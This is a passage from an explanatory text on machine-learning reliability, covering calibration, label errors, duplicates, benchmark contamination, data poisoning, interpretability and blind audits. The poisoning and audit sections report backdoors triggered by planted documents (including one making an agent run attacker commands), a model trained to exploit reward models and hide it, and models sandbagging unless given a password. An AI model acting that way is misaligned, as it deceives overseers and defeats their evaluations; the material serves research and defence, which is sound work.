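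Developers can check a model's calibration, or how well its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, but a model that is well calibrated on one data distribution may not be on another. Zech and colleagues compared predicted and actual pneumonia rates for a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH. When the predicted rate rose by 10 percentage points, the actual rate rose by only about half a point (a slope of 0.047, where 1 would mean equal increases). D'Amour and colleagues found that two of their eye-disease networks had similar calibration on every camera type used in training but clearly different calibration on a new type. Some detectors for unfamiliar inputs use disagreement between such networks as a warning.

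Language models also sound confident because of how they are tested. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", so developers who tune models to do well on such tests encourage guessing. Thin data make errors more likely. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model without further tuning to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

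This kind of overconfidence can be reduced. In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined to answer 52% of the questions, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The newer model made far fewer errors with almost as many correct answers, but it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

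### Do larger models and more varied data help?

Larger models trained on more data often handle unfamiliar inputs much better. D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with Big Transfer (BiT), a larger Google classifier first trained on about 300 million other images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
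|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT's gains were larger on the stress tests than on ordinary images, except when the researchers changed only the brightness, where they were similar. Differences between copies remained, though, and grew for low contrast and unusual settings. The comparison probably understates the differences between BiT's copies, because they all started from the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the final stage of training.

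Varied training data can make a model more accurate on other tests even when its accuracy on the ordinary test stays the same. In 2021 Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Its best version matched an older network's 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the ordinary test, but scored 72.3% on ObjectNet, where the older network scored 32.6%.

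Some of this improvement comes from turning unfamiliar inputs into familiar ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025) trained CLIP models on web images after removing those in the styles used for testing, such as drawings. They found that a significant part of the usual performance on those styles depended on having such examples in the training data. The improvement is still useful to developers, because drawings cause fewer problems, but it is weaker evidence of how a model will handle something that is missing even from the internet.

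*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tests image recognition with six new kinds of distortion designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web data. The distortions were hard for both people and current models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, but the best models matched or beat the best human participants. People therefore no longer always recognise distorted images better than models do.

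These tests change how a picture looks but not its correct label. Larger datasets may help less when the relationship between inputs and answers changes. In work by Rubachev and colleagues, for example, adding more old records made some networks perform worse under new conditions.

Combining sources can also create a shortcut that neither source had alone, as happened with the chest X-rays. The added variety seemed to help in Indiana, where the network trained on both hospitals had an AUC 0.06 to 0.09 higher than the networks trained on only one. This gain is uncertain because the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases. On test data from the training hospitals, the apparent gain was about twice as large (0.13 to 0.18). A developer who adds a data source therefore needs to check whether the source itself predicts the label, and to measure the benefit on data from a site that wasn't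 used in training.

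## What gets into training data that nobody can read?

Developers can look through a few thousand training images, but they can't read all the text that goes into a language model. One research model with 13 billion parameters had a training set of 260 billion tokens, which is small by current standards. At about 0.75 English words per token, that is about 195 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute without a pause would need about 1,500 years to finish. Reading the 33 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek's 2026 model would take about 190,000 years.

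Programs therefore do most of the checking, and people look only at samples or at items a program has flagged. This process misses accidental faults, such as wrong labels, repeated documents and leaked test questions, and can also miss text that someone planted on purpose.

### Wrong labels

Researchers have measured label errors mainly in test sets, which are smaller than training sets and which developers usually treat as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets. A program flagged examples for which a trained network gave another label a much higher probability than the existing one. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers supported its label.

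On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. For ImageNet it was 5.8%, or 2,916 of 50,000 pictures. Experts reviewed a sample of the ImageNet pictures that the program had not flagged and rejected 16% of the labels, which suggests a total error rate near 20%. But in more than half of these cases the picture showed several things, so the label was incomplete rather than false.

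Correcting the ImageNet labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 image classifiers, but it almost reversed their ranking on the mislabelled pictures. On those pictures, the network that best matched the original labels came 29th on the corrected ones, and the network that had come last came first. Some reversal is unavoidable, because an answer can't match both the wrong label and the right one. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks also learn the annotators' habitual mistakes, which raises their test scores without making them more useful. If correctable errors made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, the small network ResNet-18 would do better than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels, but a developer who saw only the original labels would choose ResNet-50.

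Tests for language models have similar error rates. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred language models, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, contain errors. The Jais 3 developers audited 69,168 test items and removed 5.3% of them, including 18.2% of the items in one medical test. About half of the removed items had a wrong official answer.

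Difficult tests are even harder to get right because few people can check the answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the corrections. The true gain may be smaller because the reviewers used models' answers as part of their evidence, which could have shifted some official answers towards the answers models tend to produce.

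Coding tests judge solutions with programs instead of labels, and those programs can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, out of 500, that an OpenAI model often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. At least 16% of the whole benchmark was therefore defective, even though experts had screened every problem before release.

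OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least about a tenth of the benchmark. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes.

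Checking every label by hand is slow. The ImageNet experts spent 67 seconds on each picture, so one expert would need about 930 hours for the test set and about 24,000 hours for the 1.28 million training pictures. Crowd workers took five seconds per picture, so five of them could each review all 5,440 flagged test pictures in a combined 38 hours. Reviewing only flagged pictures is faster, but it misses any label errors the program doesn't flag.

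Better flagging reduces the amount of checking needed to find faulty benchmark items. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) flagged items using a statistical method from educational testing that examines the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the rest. They also found that new benchmarks often copy old ones, errors included, so one wrong label can affect several tests.

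### Duplicates

Many web pages contain text copied from other pages or come from templates in which only a name or a date changes. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found that near-copies made up between 0.4% and 13.6% of the training documents in four standard datasets. One of these, a collection of web pages called C4, contained the same 61-word sentence 61,036 times, even though its makers had already removed some duplicates.

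Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. Over 1% of the text that models produced without a prompt repeated long passages of their training data word for word. After Lee and colleagues removed duplicates from the data, models did this about ten times less often and predicted new text at least as well as before. Removing duplicates also shrank some datasets by up to 19%, which makes training cheaper.

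Finding the copies takes some ingenuity. C4 has 360 million documents, and comparing every pair would mean about 65 quadrillion comparisons. Programs instead compute a short signature from each document's overlapping five-token runs, and compare in detail only documents whose signatures partly match. If two documents share a fraction s of their runs, the settings that Lee and colleagues used pick out the pair with probability

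P = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

This comes to 99.5% when s is 0.8, 30% when s is 0.7 and 0.04% when s is 0.5. The method therefore reliably finds near-identical pages but almost never finds reworded text. It can also remove text that isn't duplicated. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes accepting some false positives in order to process the whole dataset quickly and often.

The duplicates that remain can waste a lot of computation. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data in which repeated documents supplied 10% of the tokens. Repeating many documents a few times did little harm, as did repeating a few documents thousands of times. The damage peaked in between, at about 155 repeats for a model with 344 million parameters. At the worst setting, that model did only as well as one trained without repeats using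 67% of the computation. Its loss had risen by only a few per cent, but loss falls so slowly with added computation that making up even a small increase takes a lot more computation.

Current models are thousands of times larger, so the exact numbers may not carry over. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) gives a reason to expect the problem to grow. Two documents with different wording can provide much the same training signal to a capable model, and larger datasets contain more such pairs, which signatures based on wording don't find.

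### Test questions in the training data

Test questions that leak into training data cause a different kind of harm from ordinary duplicates. The model may not get worse, but its test score no longer measures what developers think it does. Researchers call this test-set contamination.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a set of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models, but at about 100 copies they jumped close to the maximum. Scores fell back to about zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, because the models had memorised solutions without learning mathematics they could apply to other problems.

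Much less repetition is enough to raise benchmark scores when it comes late in training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares versions of a model with 7 billion parameters. One version, trained further on 15,000 clean examples, averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another, trained on a similar number of examples that included three copies of those benchmarks, averaged 53.3%. A third, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. The leaked questions produced more than half the gain that came from using 80 times as many clean examples.

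Developers usually look for leaked test questions by searching the training data for long runs of matching words or characters. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model. For every problem in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, they found at least one training item that taught the solution in different words. They found the same for 76% of the problems from the programming site CodeForces. No single standard method removed more than 6.5% of these matches, and all of them together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

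Even a small share of reworded test questions in training data can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that such questions naturally make up about four in every 10,000 items. They then trained models on data containing that share of reworded questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning test, and scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In related experiments, scores on other tests of similar skills mostly did not rise, though the comparison test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored little better than chance. The researchers had found no naturally occurring counterparts of MuSR questions in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment does not show how much contamination had raised that model's published score.

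This result also weakens the common check of rewording a benchmark's questions to see whether the score drops. The score did drop for the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained. But if training on some questions also helps a model answer unseen questions of the same style, as it did on MuSR, rewording may not reveal that training.

Test questions can also get into training data by accident. One of Olmo 3's training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in a test that its developers used to report results. They have since fixed the error, which outsiders could find only because the data were public. With closed models, outsiders have to look for such errors by prompting the model. When OpenAI prompted one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, all three reproduced solutions or exact details of some SWE-bench Verified problems. OpenAI's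 GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company's auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

Filtering training data for quality can make contamination worse. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English-French models, finds that some filters meant to select good text increase the share of leaked test items. This is probably because the filters rate a clear question with a correct answer as good text.

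Private tests that nobody has posted online avoid most of these problems. They are expensive because experts must write and review new tasks. Their label errors are also harder to find because outside researchers, who found many of the errors described above by inspecting public test sets, can't inspect private ones.

### Data poisoning

People can also deliberately put misleading material into training data, which is called data poisoning. The aim is often to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

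Attackers can tamper with training data by editing public web text. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that enters a training set. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which reported the largest poisoning experiments up to then.

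Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained every combination three times with different random seeds. The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor, so that a model would produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

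The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably broken, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents affected both about equally. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest dataset, which would take 1,500 years to read.

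The table compares the two assumptions, using an average poisoned document length of 1,680 tokens. The last row is an extrapolation, since nobody has published such a test at that scale.

| Training tokens | Poisoned documents, if an attack needs 0.1% of tokens | Share of tokens, if an attack needs 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
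| 33 trillion | 20 million | 0.0000013% |

A larger dataset protects the developer if an attack needs to poison a fixed share of it, because the attacker has to write and place more text. If the attack needs a fixed number of documents, the attacker's work stays the same, while the developer collects from more places where those documents could be planted. The poisoned documents also become harder to find. Someone who knew where to look could read all 250 in about 21 hours. But an inspector who spent a year and a half reading a random thousandth of the largest dataset would have only a 22% chance of seeing even one.

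Souly and colleagues suggest that more clean data dilutes the poison but larger models learn more from each example, so the two effects may roughly cancel. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in smaller experiments with other backdoors. In one, the researchers tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed to create the backdoor.

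The main result concerns only gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a way to control a model. More complicated behaviour may need more examples. The researchers didn't put their 72 models through the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

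### Whether backdoors survive later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor meant to cause a more dangerous behaviour, running a command of the attacker's choosing. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the text. They also included the later training, using only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer.

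The backdoor survived the clean training. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of the test prompts. The rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, so the two later stages had almost no effect on it. The rates for the smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. These figures count a prompt as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower.

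The models' ordinary performance did not reveal the backdoor. After the initial training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On command-line tests without a trigger, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's command.

Hu and colleagues' 0.1% share meant about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the 250 in Souly and colleagues' study, which makes the two results hard to compare. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The near-constant count therefore holds for a simple behaviour at different model sizes, but it doesn't show how many documents other behaviours need. It is still worrying that the attacks succeeded more often on larger models, because the largest models in use are hundreds of times larger than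 those tested.

Clean data may help a backdoor to form. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 5,000 poisoned examples intended to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared. The poisoned examples had no effect on their own. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never otherwise. Longer training on the poisoned examples alone did not produce this result, so the extra training time does not explain it.

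They attribute the effect to contrast. In the poisoned examples, the task and the name always occur together, so a model can link the German answers to either. It links them mainly to the task, which is more prominent, and this has little effect on ordinary conversations. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the German answers, so the model learns to link those answers to the name instead. The same thing happened in an image classifier with a white patch as the trigger. It misread 9.8% of patched test digits as the attacker intended, and 60.5% once the training data also included clean images.

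A developer might therefore train a model on a suspicious dataset alone, see nothing wrong, and add the dataset to a larger collection, which could create the problem that the check was meant to prevent. Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models and mostly adjusted just a small set of added parameters, so it is not known how common the effect is in full-scale training. The effect also depends on the clean data. When they used general instructions instead of the similar task, the German answers fell to zero.

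Screening the examples one by one can also fail. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Keeping bad data out

The most direct defence is to know where each item came from. A provenance record lists an item's source, date, licence and later changes, and can include a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Hashes matter for image datasets that are only lists of web addresses, because the picture at an address can change after the list's makers check it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images. Comparing hashes at download would catch a replaced picture. It would also flag harmless changes, such as a resized copy, and would miss a picture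 that was already bad when first recorded.

Existing records are often poor. Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and often gave the wrong one for others. A developer could use only trusted sources, but would lose much of the variety that makes web text useful. As a compromise, Hu and colleagues recommend giving anonymous web text less weight.

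Filters can scan all the training data, but an attack may succeed if they miss just a few documents. Suppose someone plants 2,500 documents for an attack that works with 250 and fails with 100. The filter has to catch 96% of them to leave only 100, or 99.6% if the attacker plants ten times as many. Poisoned documents written as ordinary prose are hard for a filter to detect. A stricter filter that removes anything unusual would also delete many of the rare examples that are already scarce in training data.

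Deduplication needs no special processors, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the dataset. It removes poison that consists of near-identical copies, but the figures for signatures suggest that it does almost nothing against documents that share half their wording or less. Searching by meaning finds more but takes much more computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight high-end processors for 260 gigabytes of text, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's initial training data.

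### Tolerating poison and searching for triggers

Developers can also train models in a way that provably tolerates a few bad examples. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each and let the models vote. A poisoned example lies in only one part, so it can change only one vote. Moving a vote from the winning answer to the runner-up narrows the lead by two. If the winner leads by more than 2r votes, r poisoned examples cannot change the result, whatever they contain. A vote of 35 to 15 is therefore safe against nine poisoned examples.

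On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the method guaranteed that adding nine training examples could not change the answer for at least half of the test images. Accuracy was about 70%, compared with over 90% for ordinary networks, because each voting model was trained on only a fiftieth of the data. The loss of ability would be too great for the method to be practical for large language models. A guarantee against 250 documents would need a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them would leave each with about 520 million, enough for a model of 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

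A developer can search a finished model for backdoor triggers. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Wang and colleagues, describes such a search for image classifiers. For each label, a program looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to every image. A label that needs a much smaller change than the others probably has a backdoor. The method exposed all six tampered networks the researchers tried. For a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, the full search took about five hours. The method relies on the trigger being small, so it can miss a trigger spread over the whole image.

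Language models are harder to search because they have no short list of possible outputs, and the searcher may not know which bad behaviour to look for. There are also too many possible triggers to try, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences. In a 2024 competition that Rando and colleagues organised, entrants looked for triggers in five versions of a language model, knowing that each trigger would unlock harmful answers. One leading team narrowed the search by comparing the versions, since each had a different backdoor. A developer with a single suspect model cannot make this comparison and may have to look for signs of planted behaviour in the model's internal workings.

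## Can people find out what a trained model has learned?

If engineers could read a model the way they read a program, they could find a backdoor without guessing its trigger, and they could find a shortcut without collecting images from a new hospital. Researchers have several methods for looking inside a model, and some of these methods have exposed real faults. But in blind tests, people and programs using them still miss many planted flaws.

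### Why models are opaque

Secrecy is one reason people can't always find out what a trained model has learned. Companies often withhold a model's parameters and training data, so outsiders can judge only its outputs. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes how Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with another company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity. For instance, SMIRK's developers published everything, so anyone can rerun their tests.

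Models are also too big for a person to read. At one parameter a second, a person would need about three months to read SMIRK's 7.5 million parameters and about 50,000 years to read the 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek's 2026 model. Disclosure helps a little because more people can share the work and write programs to do it, but a program can search only for something that someone has described.

Even small networks are hard to read because single parameters don't correspond to human concepts, and disclosure doesn't change that. Each unit of a network, or neuron, produces a number called its activation. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models. For example, one neuron might have a high activation for both wheelchairs and cones. The usual explanation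 is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activations across many neurons.

For example, two neurons can represent three objects if a pedestrian produces the activations (1, 0), a cone (−0.5, 0.87) and a lamp post (−0.5, −0.87). Later layers can tell these patterns apart, but neither neuron stands for any one object, which makes the neurons as hard to interpret for the engineers who trained the network as for outsiders. The scheme works as long as the three objects rarely appear together. If all three appear at once, their patterns add up to (0, 0), the same as for an empty road.

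### Saliency maps

People often only want to know why a model made a particular decision. For an image classifier, a saliency map highlights the pixels that most affected the output. The simplest kind uses calculus to find how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If a model has two inputs and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, this method gives their importance as w₁ and w₂. Changing the weights should therefore change the map.

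In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps show what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or in progressively more layers, and compared the maps from before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that barely changes can't be showing what the trained network learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed the test. Their maps mostly traced the outlines of objects, which look like a sensible explanation whatever the network is doing.

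Later work narrowed this result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Even Guided Backpropagation passed the check on these images, so the outcome depends on the task as well as the method.

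A map that passes may still be wrong. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give very different explanations of the same decision, and nobody has a correct map to compare them with. A map also shows where the important pixels are but not how the network uses them. If a map for a pneumonia detector highlights the left-right marker on the X-ray, the developer has found a shortcut, but if it highlights the lung, the network may be responding to disease or to the image grain from one hospital's scanner.

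### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use models people can understand instead of explaining black boxes afterward. An explanation that matched a black box on every input could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong on some inputs, and users don't know which ones.

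Rudin and colleagues published an example of such a model in 2017, a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again from age, sex and number of earlier offences. On data from a Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts. A judge can see which facts led to a prediction and object to them. If a pneumonia model of this kind relied on the hospital, people could see that by reading its rules.

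Researchers disagree about whether making a model readable reduces its accuracy. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* says it is unclear that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and that most developers don't try to build a readable model. This criticism is fair when the inputs are a table of meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure. It is much weaker for images and text, because a short rule about individual pixels can't identify a pedestrian.

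People can interpret part of how a concept bottleneck model works. A network first estimates concepts that people have chosen, such as "head" and "legs", and a simple formula then combines them into an answer. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy often falls when the chosen concepts leave out something useful. Newer versions recover the lost accuracy by letting through extra information that people can't interpret. An ordinary network still estimates the concepts, so people can check how the model combines them but not whether it will miss a leg under a long coat.

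### Tracing features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how an existing network computes its answers. Since single neurons rarely match concepts, researchers look for patterns of activation that do, which they call features. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns dᵢ and rewrites each list of activations h as a sum of a few of them:

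h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Training minimises the squared error of this sum plus a penalty on the sizes of the coefficients aᵢ that keeps most of them at zero. With enough road scenes, such a network could recover the three patterns for pedestrian, cone and lamp post from the two neurons above. But training does not reward patterns that people can understand. A person or another model has to name each pattern afterwards by examining the inputs that activate it most, and the name may describe something that tends to occur with what actually activates it.

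Researchers can test whether a feature is named correctly by changing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example from a 2025 Anthropic study, in which researchers asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature linked to Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step, because the answer might not have changed as predicted.

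A circuit is a set of connected features that produces a behaviour. Tracing one is slow and has taken a great deal of human effort for each prompt. The traced features also belonged to a more readable network trained to imitate the original. Most methods explain the choice of one token, but the behaviours that worry developers can unfold over thousands of tokens. Barez and colleagues add that a trace may find one pathway and miss others that contribute to the same answer.

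*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that avoids much of this labour. One copy of a language model turns a list of activations into a few lines of English, and a second copy turns the English back into activations. The pair is trained to make the reconstructed activations closely match the originals. The versions for Anthropic's models recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

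The method helped find a real fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language long before the answer switched to it, as though the user's English were a translation. The researchers then searched for and found training examples with a translated question and an untranslated answer.

The explanations also contain many false statements. For example, the explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the explanation contains enough information to identify the activations, not that it describes them accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answer this with experiments. When Claude was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the explanation to say "mouse"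 and converted the edit into a change in the activations, which altered the rhyme about half the time. They recommend trusting recurring themes over single statements and confirming them by other means.

### Tracing an output to its training data

Training-data attribution looks for the examples that led a model to behave as it does. The direct way is to remove an example, retrain and compare, which is far too expensive to repeat for every example. Influence functions estimate the result instead. If a training example z gets a small extra weight ε in the average loss, the parameters θ change by about

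Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is a matrix that describes how the average loss curves around θ. Researchers can use the change in the parameters to estimate the change in any output.

Suppose a model's only parameter, θ, is the average of ten numbers, which is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. With the loss ½(θ − y)² for each number y, H is 1 and the gradient for the 14 is 5 − 14 = −9. Removing the 14 corresponds to ε = −1/10, so the formula predicts that the average will change by −0.9, to 4.1. The true average of the other nine numbers is 4.0.

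H is enormous for a neural network, with about 56 trillion entries even for SMIRK's small detector. Approximations treat each layer separately and split its part of H into two smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this cuts a trillion entries to two million. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which it seldom does. Barez and colleagues describe newer versions that drop this assumption, but these estimate the effect of a small adjustment to the existing model, which may differ from the effect of retraining it.

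Estimates of how individual training examples influence a language model are still unreliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the examples. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the most influential examples for a factual answer do not always state the fact, although this gap narrows in larger models.

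A simpler method, OLMoTrace, searches the training data for long word-for-word matches with a model's output. Given a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, it finds the phrases about her birthplace and Eurovision win. It is useful for memorised text but can't explain an answer that combines many sources in new words. It also needs access to the training data, which most companies don't provide.

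*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that people should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about what to train on. By that standard, the investigation of the Russian answers was more successful than most, since it led the developers to specific faulty data. But they found those data by forming a hypothesis and searching for matching examples, without calculating influence.

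### Blind searches for planted flaws

People can easily find a convincing explanation for a flaw they already know about. Blind tests are harder because one group plants a flaw in a model and another has to find it without knowing what it is.

In a 2025 test at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, the trained model put chocolate in recipes because its training data included documents claiming that reward models give such recipes higher scores. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that examined the model discovered its hidden objective.

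Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that access to the training data was crucial to that success. Their own version of the test used AI agents as the searchers. Agents that could search only the early training text often looked for "reward model" and found the telltale documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they spent most of their effort there, where they expected the problem to be.

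The search was much harder without training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts when they could read activations as text, and in under 3% with other tools. If attempts were independent, 15 of them would have about an 88% chance of producing at least one correct report, but a developer who didn't already know the objective would have to work out which report was correct. The result also depended on which layer the tool read. At a later layer, its output described the model's odd habits but not the reason behind them.

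A human team did worse in a test that also counted false alarms as errors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five language models. Two sandbagged, meaning they scored below their real ability on some tests unless the input contained a password. The other three had odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging.

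The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's outputs, so their wrong answers looked natural. The searchers also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise a property, here deception, from a model's activations. A probe correctly identified one sandbagging model, but the double negatives caused false alarms, and they did not know which results to trust.

They then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored a sandbagging model's full performance, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too. The team ended with two of five right, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from random guessing. The restored performance still suggests that a developer can train every model this way before testing it, without knowing which ones sandbag.

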